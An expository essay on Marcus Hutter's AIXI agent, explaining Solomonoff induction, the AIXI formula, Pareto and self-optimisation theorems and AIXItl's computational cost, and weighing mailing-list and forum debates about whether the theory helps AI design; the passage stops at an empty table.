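# Are Hutter's Theorems About AIXI Useful for Designing AI, Given That AIXI Cannot Be Run?

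## What AIXI is and what Hutter proved about it

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns and acts as well as possible in any environment a computer program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories, sequential decision theory and Solomonoff induction. The first is the mathematics of choosing actions when you know how the world will respond, and the second is a method of prediction for when you don't. No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter proved theorems about it, and researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether such theorems help people build AI systems or make them safe.

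Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that nobody can run, to write down the whole problem of intelligence before considering how much computation solving it would take. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he asks the reader to suppose that computing power were unlimited. Perfect chess would then be trivial, since a program could search every line of play to the end, but driving a car would still be hard because nobody has written down exactly what problem a driver is solving.

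### Actions, observations and rewards

The setting is the usual one in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. In each numbered cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation (such as a camera image or an opponent's chess move) and a reward, a number between zero and some fixed maximum. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is any rule that takes a history and returns an action. An environment is any rule that takes a history plus the latest action and returns probabilities for what comes next. The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can up to some final cycle $m$, called the horizon.

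Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment has a manageable number of states and that the agent returns to them repeatedly. Hutter assumes neither. The next observation may depend on anything that has happened so far, and Hutter had in mind agents with video input whose lifetimes are far too short for them to see the same input twice.

If the agent knows the environment's probabilities, it can find the best policy with a simple but enormous calculation. It builds a tree of every possible action, every possible response to each action, and so on up to cycle $m$. Working back from the end of the tree, it averages the total reward over the responses, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest average at each step. The horizon matters because an agent that looked only one reward ahead would play terribly in, for example, a chess environment that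 gives a reward of 1 for a won game and 0 at every other move.

So the known case holds no mystery. Hutter's problem was what to put in place of the probabilities when the agent doesn't know them.

### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out a general method of prediction based on a way of measuring simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to spell out the flips. Switching to a different universal machine changes these lengths by at most a constant, roughly the length of the program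 that lets one machine imitate the other.

Now feed the machine random coin flips as its program. The chance of hitting on one particular program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Solomonoff's probability for a string $x$ is the total weight of all the programs whose output starts with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

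Here $U$ is the universal machine, $p$ is a program, and $x*$ means "$x$ followed by anything". To predict the next bit after $x$, we compare the total weight of the programs that continue with a 0 to the total weight of those that continue with a 1. Both sums exclude programs whose output has disagreed with the data, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

Solomonoff published the method in 1964 and, fourteen years later, a theorem about how well it works. Suppose some computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits, and the predictor doesn't know $\mu$. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for a 0 and the true probability, and square it. Average over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce, then add up the results over all steps, to infinity. The total is at most

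$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

plus a constant that depends on the machine. If the shortest program for $\mu$ is 1,000 bits long, the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is about 347 at most. A sum of infinitely many squares can stay finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

This holds because the mixture contains $\mu$ itself, with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. The predictor therefore gives any string at least about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predictor's is then at most about $K(\mu)\ln 2$, and the total squared error is at most half of that.

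The bound is easier to picture for a sequence with no randomness. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* proves that the probabilities the predictor gives to the wrong next bit add up to at most $K \ln 2$, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, restate this result with the additive constant made explicit. If $K$ is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693. Each time the predictor favors the wrong bit, it adds at least 1/2 to the sum, so it can do this at most about 1,400 times over the whole sequence.

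Hutter extended the result from probabilities to decisions. Suppose each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, depending on the outcome, and let $L$ be the total expected loss of a predictor that knows $\mu$. The total expected loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds $L$ by at most $2\ln 2\,K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L \ln 2\,K(\mu)}$. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits and $L$ is one million, the excess is at most about 54,000, or about 5 per cent of $L$.

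These results are strong, but they have limits. The squared-error bound covers only the total, not when the errors occur, so some of the 347 could come a million steps in. It rules out nothing over the first 346 steps of a 1,000-bit environment, because no single squared error can exceed one. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore treats the bound as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. The environment must also be computable, and the predictor's guesses must not affect what comes next.

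### The AIXI formula

An agent is no spectator. Hutter's step was to let each program take the agent's actions as input, so that programs become candidate environments, and then to put the Solomonoff weights where the known probabilities used to stand. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

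where $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards. It reads most easily from the right.

- The last sum runs over programs $q$. Run on the universal machine with the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as input, each $q$ outputs a stream of observations and rewards. A program counts only if it reproduces the actual history exactly and then goes on to the particular future under consideration. Each one that counts contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$.
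- The bracket $(r_k+\cdots+r_m)$ is the total reward in that future, from the present cycle to the horizon.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the tree search from the known case. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum stands for the agent's own best choice at that point.
- "Arg max" means the action that gives the largest value. AIXI takes that one action, receives a real observation and reward, and does the whole calculation again with a longer history.

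AIXI learns because the last sum in its equation excludes programs that contradict the history. It has no learning module and no rule for when to experiment.

The user must still choose a universal machine and a horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts reward. The universal machine determines which programs count as short, and Hutter thought this choice had little effect. He worried more about the horizon, because an infinite one can lead to very bad behavior. In one example, a stretch of $\sqrt{l}$ days' work earns $l$ days of holiday, and only holidays carry reward. An agent with a fixed lifespan works first and then rests, but an agent with no last day always does better by working a little longer before it stops, so it never stops and gets no reward.

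### A worked example

Real AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, but three are enough to show how it chooses. Suppose the agent has two buttons, and only the following environments fit its history so far. (The names and numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Share of total | Left button pays | Right button pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dud | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/7 | 1/2 | 0 |
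| Jackpot | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Trap | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/7 | 1/2 | 0, and neither button ever pays again |

Let $m$ be the number of cycles remaining. If the agent always presses the left button, it earns $m/2$ and learns nothing about which environment it is in, because the left button works the same way in all three.

Pressing right first splits them. With probability 2/7 the button pays 1. Dud and Trap are then out, and the agent keeps pressing right for a total of $m$. With probability 5/7 it pays nothing. Jackpot is then out, Dud is four times as likely as Trap, and the best the agent can do is go back to the left button, which earns $(m-1)/2$ in Dud and nothing in Trap. The expected total is

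$$\frac{2}{7}\,m + \frac{4}{7}\cdot\frac{m-1}{2} = \frac{4m-2}{7}$$

With one cycle left, this comes to 2/7 for the right button and 1/2 for the left, so the agent presses left. With four cycles left, the two plans tie at 2. With ten left, the right button is worth about 5.43 and the left 5. The agent then presses right, even though that first press alone has a lower expected reward, because the formula already includes the value of what the agent learns from it.

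The weights matter as much as the horizon. On a universal machine where Trap was the 2-bit program and Dud the 4-bit one, pressing right first would have a value of $(5m-1)/14$. This is below $m/2$ for every $m$, so the agent would never press the right button.

### Pareto optimality

Hutter believed that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but proved much less. Hutter's 2003 introduction gives arguments, but not a proof, for the claim that AIXI is "universally optimal", meaning that no program learns significantly faster. Hutter also defines an ordering of agents by intelligence in which AIXI comes top, but the ordering scores agents by their expected reward under the Solomonoff weights, which is the quantity AIXI maximises.

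The first theorem is about Pareto optimality, a term from economics. A policy is Pareto optimal for a class of environments if no other policy gets at least as much reward in every environment of the class and strictly more in at least one. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter proved that an agent which maximises expected reward over a weighted mixture of environments, as AIXI does, is always Pareto optimal for the class in the mixture, provided every weight is above zero. The proof takes a few lines. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, its weighted average reward would be higher than the agent's. But the agent's policy already maximises that average, so no such policy can exist.

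The button example shows that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. With ten cycles to go, the agent that tries the right button first earns 4.5 in Dud, 10 in Jackpot and 0 in Trap. A timid agent that always presses left earns 5 in each. Neither beats the other in all three environments, and both are Pareto optimal. The test does rule out an agent that always presses right, which matches the first agent in Jackpot and Trap but earns 0 in Dud. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent and was right not to rest his case on it, because *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the full class of environments AIXI considers.

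Hutter also proved a "balanced" version. If a rival beats the mixture agent in some environments, it must lose at least as much in others, with each gain and loss multiplied by the environment's weight. This version does distinguish the two agents above. Switching from the curious agent to the timid one gains 0.5 in Dud and 5 in Trap but loses 5 in Jackpot, a weighted net loss of 3/7. But this only restates that the curious agent has the higher weighted average, so it gives anyone who doubts the weights no reason to prefer that agent.

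### The self-optimising property

The second theorem is more interesting, because it compares the agent with one given the true environment from the start. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, as the horizon grows, its average reward per cycle converges to the best possible average in every environment of the class. (Strictly, the policy may be different for each horizon.) Hutter proved that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, the mixture agent for that class is self-optimising too, with no other condition on the class. A parallel theorem covers agents that discount later rewards, and in that case a single policy serves for all time.

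The result depends on this condition, which fails for the three button environments. An agent must press the right button at some point to do well in Jackpot but must never press it to do well in Trap, and the two environments look exactly alike until the agent presses it. Without Trap, the condition holds, because an agent can press right once, see what happens, and then stick with the better button. This loses at most half a unit of reward, and the effect on average reward vanishes as the horizon grows.

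Hutter gives a starker example of the failure. In each of two environments, the agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where it gets full reward forever, or to hell, where it gets none. The environments differ only in which action leads where, so no policy can do well in both. The class of all computable environments contains this pair, so it has no self-optimising policy and the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI itself. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) correctly describes Pareto optimality as a result about AIXI and self-optimisation as a result about a variant of it.

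The variants still cover a fair range of problems. Hutter lists bandit problems (repeated choices among slot machines with unknown odds), repeated games, classification tasks and ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Ergodic", in Hutter's sense, means that some policy visits every state again and again, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

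### How fast does the agent learn?

For prediction, total expected squared error is at most 347 or 693, depending on the version of the bound, if the shortest program for the environment is a thousand bits long. Hutter explained why no bound of this form can exist for AIXI as an acting agent.

The Solomonoff weights also converge to the truth for an agent, but only along the path the agent actually takes, because it sees only the results of its own actions. In the buttons example, an agent that looks just one reward ahead presses left, correctly predicts a reward of 1/2, and keeps doing this forever. If the real environment is Jackpot, its predictions are perfect, but it earns half of what it could.

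Even an agent that explores may have to search for a long time. Hutter considered a world in which one output out of a large number is correct and gives a reward of 1, and every other output gives 0. A combination lock with a 20-bit code is an example. There are about a million codes, each failed attempt rules out only one, and for any policy the correct code could be the one it tries last. The number of mistakes can therefore grow like $2^{K(\mu)}$. In prediction it grows like $K(\mu)$ because, as Hutter put it, every error eliminates half of the programs. This applies to every agent, so it is hardly a defect of AIXI, but it does mean that no useful bound on an acting agent's errors can depend on the environment's complexity alone.

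Hutter does give convergence rates in restricted cases. For a finite class of ergodic Markov decision processes, the gap between the mixture agent's average reward and the best possible average shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/3}$, up to a constant, where $m$ is the horizon. Making the horizon a thousand times longer cuts that bound to a tenth. The difficulty is the size of the constant. If some policy comes within $\Delta$ of the best total reward in every environment of a class, then Hutter's theorem puts the mixture agent within $\Delta$ divided by the weight of the true environment. If the only environments are Dud and Jackpot, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, and $\Delta$ is 1/2, the shortfall is at most 0.75 in Dud and 1.5 in Jackpot, which is a good guarantee. With Solomonoff weights and a 1,000-bit environment, the weight is $2^{-1000}$, so the bound is about $10^{301}$ times $\Delta$.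 Hutter remarked that theorems about learning in the limit are often too weak to be useful in practice, but hoped that they pointed in the right direction.

### Uncomputable and intractable

People who say that AIXI "can't be run" often don't distinguish between intractable and uncomputable problems. A problem is intractable if a program could solve it in principle but would need more time or memory than any real computer has. Playing perfect chess by exhaustive search is intractable because the search would eventually finish but would take far too long. A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve it, however long it runs.

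AIXI is uncomputable, for a reason that already applies to prediction alone. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The proof assumes that some program predicts well on every computable sequence. It then builds a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down whichever next bit the program gives a probability of at most one half. This procedure can be computed, so the sequence is computable. But the program never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it fails on this sequence, which contradicts the assumption. Any predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences, as Solomonoff's does, is therefore uncomputable.

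Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints some string, you would have to know that no shorter program will ever print it, and some of the shorter programs are still running. Your estimate can only fall as you find shorter programs, but you never learn whether it has reached the true value. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its estimate and eventually converge to the right value, but you can't tell how close it is at any point. Sterkenburg points out that, unlike with Kolmogorov complexity, a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

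Because AIXI is uncomputable, Hutter defined AIXItl, a variant that considers only programs of length at most $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. AIXItl is computable but intractable, since its computation time is of order $t \cdot 2^l$.

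## The case that AIXI is useless for building AI

People who wanted to build AI started dismissing AIXI within a couple of years of its publication. Their best evidence was AIXItl, Hutter's attempt to turn AIXI's uncomputable definition into a program that somebody could run. Such a program could have made the definition worth having, but AIXItl takes so long to run that no plausible improvement in hardware would help.

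### How AIXItl works

Hutter first considered, and rejected, the obvious way to make AIXI computable, which is to limit the sum in its formula to environment programs that are short and fast. The limited version still searches the whole tree of possible futures, and he could show only that it matches other agents that do the same. In chess, this means it would beat a program that examines every line of play in a fixed time, but such a program plays very badly.

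AIXItl searches over agents instead of environments. A candidate is any program of at most $l$ bits that reads the history and outputs an action within $t$ steps. Ideally, AIXItl would compare candidates by their expected future reward under the Solomonoff weights, but no program can calculate that. So Hutter required each candidate to output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. A worthless program could output an enormous estimate, so AIXItl admits a candidate only if it finds a proof that the estimate never exceeds the true expected reward.

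The whole procedure is:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits, where $l_P$ is a limit on proof length, and check whether it is a valid proof, in some fixed system of logic, that a particular program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program hasn't answered after $t$ steps, stop it and set its rating to zero.
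4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
5. Receive an observation and a reward, then go back to step 3.

In an invented example, three programs survive the first two steps. In the current cycle, one outputs "left" with a rating of 4, another outputs "right" with a rating of 6, and the third runs out of time. AIXItl outputs "right", the action with the highest rating. In the next cycle, a different program may have the highest rating. If ten cycles remain and no reward can exceed 1, a program that rates itself 1,000 would not survive the first two steps, because it would need a proof of a false statement.

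Good candidates can pass because a program can approximate expected reward under the Solomonoff weights from below. It can add up part of the total, stop, and report that partial sum, and it's easy to prove that the sum isn't too high. With enough time, such ratings come as close as you like to the true value.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program that fits the length and time limits and has a short enough proof that it never overrates itself. This is nearly true by construction, since the algorithm picks the highest rating. Hutter also claimed that if any computable solution to the problem of AI exists, AIXItl is one. That goes further than the theorem, and he listed the gaps himself. A program might act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high rating in the time allowed. It might also never overrate itself but have no proof of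 this, or only a very long one. And because AIXItl can switch programs in every cycle, each program has to be able to take over from another, which Hutter compared to continuing somebody else's game of chess.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example of a program that lacks the proof AIXItl requires. The program lists the consequences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and outputs an impossibly high rating if it reaches a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it never does, but by Gödel's theorem they can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the program is safe to admit. The paper calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and proposes dropping the proofs. A policy arbitrarily close to AIXI's in value is limit computable, so one can run the program that approximates it and stop after a fixed time. The result is computable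 and, unlike AIXItl, converges to AIXI as the time limit grows.

### The cost of one action

In each cycle, AIXItl runs up to about $2^l$ programs for up to $t$ steps each, so its computation time per cycle is of order $t \cdot 2^l$. Hutter already gave this figure in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the April 2000 report that introduced the theory.

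There are $2^{100}$ programs of 100 bits, or about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, about as many as a leading supercomputer, would need $1.27 \times 10^{12}$ seconds, or about 40,000 years, to run each program for a single step and choose one action.

These limits are unrealistically favorable to AIXItl. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and a program can't read its history in one step. A computer a million times faster would let us increase the program length by only 20 bits, or two and a half characters. A program of a thousand characters has 8,000 bits, and there are about $10^{2408}$ programs of that length.

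The search for proofs takes even more computation, although AIXItl has to do it only once. It takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and $l_P$ has to be larger than $l$ because a proof about a program must specify the program. Even if 200-bit proofs were enough, which they wouldn't be, the same supercomputer would need about $10^{39}$ years before its first action. Hutter accepted that for any realistic lifetime, this search would take much more computation than all the cycles together.

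Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, pointed out that Levin search, an older method that also tries all short programs, has the same factor of $2^l$ as AIXItl, and that researchers had used it successfully on a variety of problems. He thought a direct implementation of AIXItl might therefore work in toy environments such as the prisoner's dilemma. By 2003 he was saying that direct implementation was "at best" possible in such environments, and that removing the factor without losing generality would almost certainly be very difficult. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still described the computation as impossible in practice. It also covers a later variant by Susumu Katayama, which limits the computation in a different way but also has an exponential factor.

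### Goertzel's message of November 2002

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the best-known early version of the objection on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can handle a wide range of problems. Hutter keeps excerpts of the exchange on his website under the title *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*.

Goertzel had written that there was a general problem of intelligence, but nobody could solve it without infinite computational resources. James Rogers, another member of the list, asked what infinite resources had to do with it. Goertzel replied that you first have to define intelligence, and that many definitions describe a system that interacts with a changing environment and maximises some quantity. His own definition, "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", could be put in this form. For any such definition, Hutter's work describes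 a program that achieves intelligence if it has infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor.

AIXItl doesn't need infinite resources. Goertzel summarised its guarantee as being as intelligent as any program up to a given length $l$, within constant multiplicative and additive factors. The multiplicative constant is $2^l$, and the additive one is the time spent searching for proofs. Computer scientists often ignore constants when they compare algorithms, because constants don't grow with the size of the input, but Goertzel explained that these cover the work of trying every other possible program before finding the best one. He concluded that AIXItl was "not really going to be a good way to create an AGI software program".

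To show how little design there was in it, he described a simpler system that would behave similarly. It has a data store, a main program and a "metaprogram". The data store records everything the system has sensed and every internal state it has been in. The metaprogram searches all programs below a certain length for the one with the highest expected value, judging by the stored data, and installs it as the main program. This is easy to describe only because the description leaves out how to do the search, which is where all of the difficulty lies.

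Goertzel still called Hutter's work "highly significant", because he thought it established that, for anyone who accepts a definition of this form, creating AGI is basically a problem of space and time efficiency. He added that the result isn't relevant to people who don't think of intelligence as maximising something. He also pointed out that it couldn't refute the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that real general intelligence depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Goertzel said Hutter's mathematics didn't rule out that AGI might be possible in principle on an ordinary computer but practical only on exotic hardware, though he strongly doubted this.

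### Does the concession help a designer?

Hutter had made almost the same claim himself two years earlier, in 2000. He wrote that he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", but admitted that this was in no way a solution and seemed only to have moved the problem to a different level.

Both agreed that the remaining problem was efficiency, but Hutter's theorem offers very little guidance on how to achieve it. The theorem assumes that some program of length $l$ acts intelligently within $t$ steps, then shows that AIXItl can match it (if the required proof exists) using $2^l$ times the computation time. It doesn't show that such a program exists, and anyone who already believes one does hardly needs the theorem to conclude that an exhaustive search would eventually find it.

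Goertzel (2000) had made a similar argument without using AIXI. In a December 2000 message titled *Is generalisation a limit to intelligence?*, he wrote that evolutionary computing, or even random search over programs, would in principle be enough to create a thinking machine. The machine would need fast processors, a huge memory, a very long life and an environment that didn't kill it while it was still stupid. Since we have none of these, he said, a real thinking machine needs something much more specialised and complicated.

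The factor of $2^l$ is also the same for every problem, so it doesn't help a designer tell easy problems from hard ones. One of Hutter's own examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of towns. An agent that knows the distances and has unlimited computing power can check every route and give the perfect answer on its first try. Hutter called this "overkill" and admitted that it contributes nothing to solving the problem, because it replaces a hard computation with an uncomputable one.

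RSA encryption is an even clearer case. Anyone who can factor a large public number into two primes can read the messages. AIXI would need very little experience to learn how to do this, since "factor the number, then decrypt" is a short rule. RSA is secure only because the factoring takes too long, but AIXI is defined as having unlimited computing time. Hutter considered this separation of learning from computing one of the theory's key insights because it made an elegant theory possible, but it leaves out the hard part of building a system.

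Goertzel made a deeper objection of this kind to theories of optimal prediction in general. He argued that the key properties of the human mind come from its shortage of memory and processing speed. We have separate short-term and long-term memories, and we use quick, unreliable intuition for most things because careful reasoning takes a lot of computation. An agent with unlimited resources would need none of this. If Goertzel was right, assuming unlimited computing power removes most of what a designer needs to understand, and adding a time limit to the finished theory won't restore it. I think this is a much better argument against AIXI than the size of $2^l$, which might only show that AIXItl was a poor first attempt.

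Hutter thought AIXItl resembled human thinking, because people also consider several possible actions, estimate their consequences and choose the best. He thought it was inferior to human thinking only in the computation time it needed. But he also raised the possibility that evolution, through an enormous amount of computation, has stored results in our genes that no short program could work out in a reasonable time. In that case, he wrote, it would be impossible in principle to derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of AI. He did not estimate how likely this was.

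### Rogers's reply

Rogers replied to Goertzel that the tractability problem "isn't as bad as it seems". He agreed that the mathematics implies exponential growth in computation, but thought the exponent could be much smaller in practice than most people believed. He estimated that it could be small enough for at least human-level AGI on silicon, although the computation needed would start to climb steeply soon after that.

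Exponential growth in computation is indeed harmless if the exponent stays small, and a critic in a later forum discussion conceded that human-level AI might be feasible even if the computation AGI needs grows exponentially. AIXItl, though, could only run programs far too short to be useful. Suppose it has to act once a second on our supercomputer, and each program gets a million steps. It can then run $10^{12}$ programs per cycle, so the maximum program length $l$ is at most about 40 bits, or five characters.

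Choosing a programming language in which useful programs are very short would shrink the exponent. A forum commenter later proposed this as a remedy for the large constants, provided you know which language to use. But a language that can express an intelligent agent in 40 bits would have to contain nearly all of the agent already. The designer would have to build that much of the agent into the language first, and Hutter's theorem doesn't show how.

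So Rogers must have had some other algorithm in mind, which he didn't describe. He sounded less optimistic about published work two years later in *Structure of AI* (2004), where he called the pure form of the theory "utterly intractable", mainly because of Solomonoff induction, and said that no useful and tractable approximation had appeared in the literature since the 1970s. He still thought the theory important, because it reduced general AI to the long-standing computer science problem of making induction tractable. In *is the mind a computer* (2009), he compared AIXI to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which real systems can also only approximate. The comparison makes AIXI look a bit more practical than it is. A laptop has limited memory but otherwise does what a Turing machine does at a useful speed, while AIXItl is too slow to do the same for AIXI.

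### The forum arguments

The dispute later continued on online forums, where critics put the objection more bluntly.

One critic said that Hutter and his collaborator Shane Legg had contradicted themselves by describing a maximally intelligent being that was completely useless. The critic argued that intelligence is useful, so if their most intelligent possible agent is useless, they must have made a mistake. A defender asked where Legg or Hutter had called AIXI useless. The critic couldn't find a reference, but replied that the two admitted it was uncomputable and had no working code that beat existing methods on a real problem. The defender answered that AIXI had only ever been an abstract model.

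I don't think it is a contradiction for an agent to rank highest on Hutter's measure of intelligence and still be useless, because the measure counts the reward an agent collects and ignores how long it takes to compute its actions. The critic could fairly say that leaving out computation time was the mistake. Another commenter proposed a measure of intelligence that accounts for limited resources, and said that only such a measure could seriously show AIXItl to be smarter than a human brain. On Hutter's terms, AIXItl matches the brain only with a slowdown by a factor of 2^l, where l is the length of a program that emulates a brain.

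Even the defender objected to Hutter's description of AIXItl as superior to "any other time t and space l bounded agent". The word "other" suggests that AIXItl itself runs within time $t$, but it takes about $2^l$ times as long.

In a related argument about data compression, somebody suggested that uncomputability wasn't a problem because you could search through the possible programs and skip any that ran for more than an hour. An opponent calculated that if only a tenth of programs got stuck, it would still take almost 400 years to get through all the programs of up to 24 bits. That figure is right, since there are about 34 million such programs and 3.4 million of them would use up their full hour. The reply was that the method was supposed to be computable, not fast. That is a fair reply about computability, but the original question was how to build an intelligent machine.

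Critics also called AIXItl brute-force search. They were right, although a defender objected that it was a "true self-optimizing search". The algorithm's first step checks every string of a given length, and Hutter himself called it blind exhaustive search. But one critic went too far in claiming that AIXI is optimal only if all solutions are equally likely and nothing can be learned from a failed attempt. The Solomonoff weights are much larger for short programs, and the agent rules out environments as it learns.

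The sharpest exchange was over the claim that every intelligent system approximates AIXI. Rogers had made a similar claim in 2004, writing that all intelligent systems must derive from the theory in some fashion. A critic agreed that every intelligent system approximates AIXI but said the claim was empty. If AIXI is by definition the best possible agent, then any progress towards better agents counts as an approximation to it, whatever ideas the designers used. He compared this to calling a hot-air balloon an approach to landing on the Moon. When a system works, he argued, it will be because of the designers' ideas.

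Defenders answered that some problems can't be solved without an exponential search, so it was unreasonable to expect a universal problem solver to avoid one. The critic replied that engineers deal with this by giving up on universality. Freight scheduling software, for example, solves enough cases well enough to sell. Another defender objected to the balloon analogy because there is a limit to how high a balloon can rise, even in theory. That objection is reasonable, because some approximations do converge to AIXI given enough time, but it doesn't help anyone who has to stop after a year. The most promising answer was that AIXI works so strangely that it could easily stimulate new ideas. The critic expected at most useful spin-offs, like those from earlier approaches to AGI, and predicted that AIXI wouldn't be a viable route to AGI.

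Some of the people who recommended AIXI didn't dispute the main objection. When Matt Mahoney wrote to the AGI mailing list that good approximations to AIXI were "intractable beyond toy problems", a member who signed as Jan agreed, and said he had offered AIXI "as an inspiration, not as a solution". He thought a newcomer would waste less time starting from a definition with known problems than from nothing. According to Jan's notes on Hutter's talks, Hutter said that perhaps he just wasn't smart enough to come up with a theory that included limits on computation, which AIXI ignores.

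## The case that its theorems can still guide design

Someone can fully accept the objection about computation and still think AIXI is worth studying. You don't have to run an algorithm to prove things about it, and proofs about the best possible agent might help people who are building much worse ones. In the course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter asks whether the field should build systems by trial and error, counting each one that seems smarter than its predecessors as a success, or imitate living organisms. He answers that researchers need, and already have, "theories which can guide our search for intelligent algorithms".

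Much of this guidance would come from the definition of AIXI even if no one had proved anything about it. The definition gives designers something to approximate, a way to score agents and a way to divide up the work. Designers do need a theorem, however, to show that a goal is out of reach.

### Something to approximate

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls AIXI a gold standard that practical general-purpose programs should aim for. He writes that most AI research works from the bottom up, extending existing algorithms to more problems. A top-down approach starts from a general principle and derives workable approximations to it.

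His example is minimax search, the method behind classical chess programs. Searching every game to its end is intractable, so a chess program looks some moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. The full search is still useful to the programmer because it defines the value being estimated.

AIXI could do the same for intelligence in general because Hutter specified it almost completely. Once you fix the possible actions and observations, the universal machine and the agent's lifetime, AIXI's behavior is fully determined. Bayesian statistics leaves more open, since it doesn't specify which prior probabilities to start from. A designer who wonders whether a general agent should be curious, or should trust a teacher, can therefore ask what AIXI would do and know that the question has a right answer.

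Hutter lists many abilities, including creativity, association and self-awareness, and argues that AIXI has all or most of those a rational agent should have, but he says that most of these claims still need work. Even for prediction, he could prove only weak and limited results about how well AIXI does when it is rewarded for correct predictions. He found this curious, because AIXI contains Solomonoff's predictor and so would be expected to predict optimally.

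A designer also needs some way to tell whether a program is getting closer to the target. One forum commenter compared AIXI to the full simulation of light in computer graphics, which programmers approximate to save time while losing as little accuracy as possible. But graphics programmers can check an approximation by running the full simulation overnight and comparing the two pictures. Nobody can check a program against AIXI this way, except perhaps in tiny problems such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where Hutter reports that a brute-force approximation is feasible.

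A target can also mislead. In the 2002 exchange that Hutter kept as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, Rogers called the theory "great stuff" but "subtly misleading", because it led people to ignore things they should examine more critically. He said he wasn't free to say what those things were, so his complaint is hard to assess.

### A yardstick for intelligence

Hutter hoped that a formal definition of intelligence would let people compare rival approaches and judge the field's progress. The best-known attempt at such a definition is by Hutter and Shane Legg, then his doctoral student.

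Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from tests for people and animals. An IQ score compares a person with a group of other people. That wouldn't work for machines, since some could be many orders of magnitude better than others and the whole group would keep changing, so they wanted an absolute scale. From animal research they took the use of rewards. You can't explain a task to a rat, but you can feed it when it does the right thing. (They noted a drawback, which is that an animal may fail only because it never worked out what the task was.)

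Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to do well in a wide range of environments. The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Without this cap, a few very generous environments could swamp the rest.
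- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$ over its whole life, a number between 0 and 1.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity.
- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The earlier buttons example shows how this works. The three environments, Dud, Jackpot and Trap, have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and each agent gets ten presses. Dividing all rewards by ten keeps any total from exceeding 1.

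| Agent | Dud | Jackpot | Trap | Score | Score if Dud and Trap swap weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
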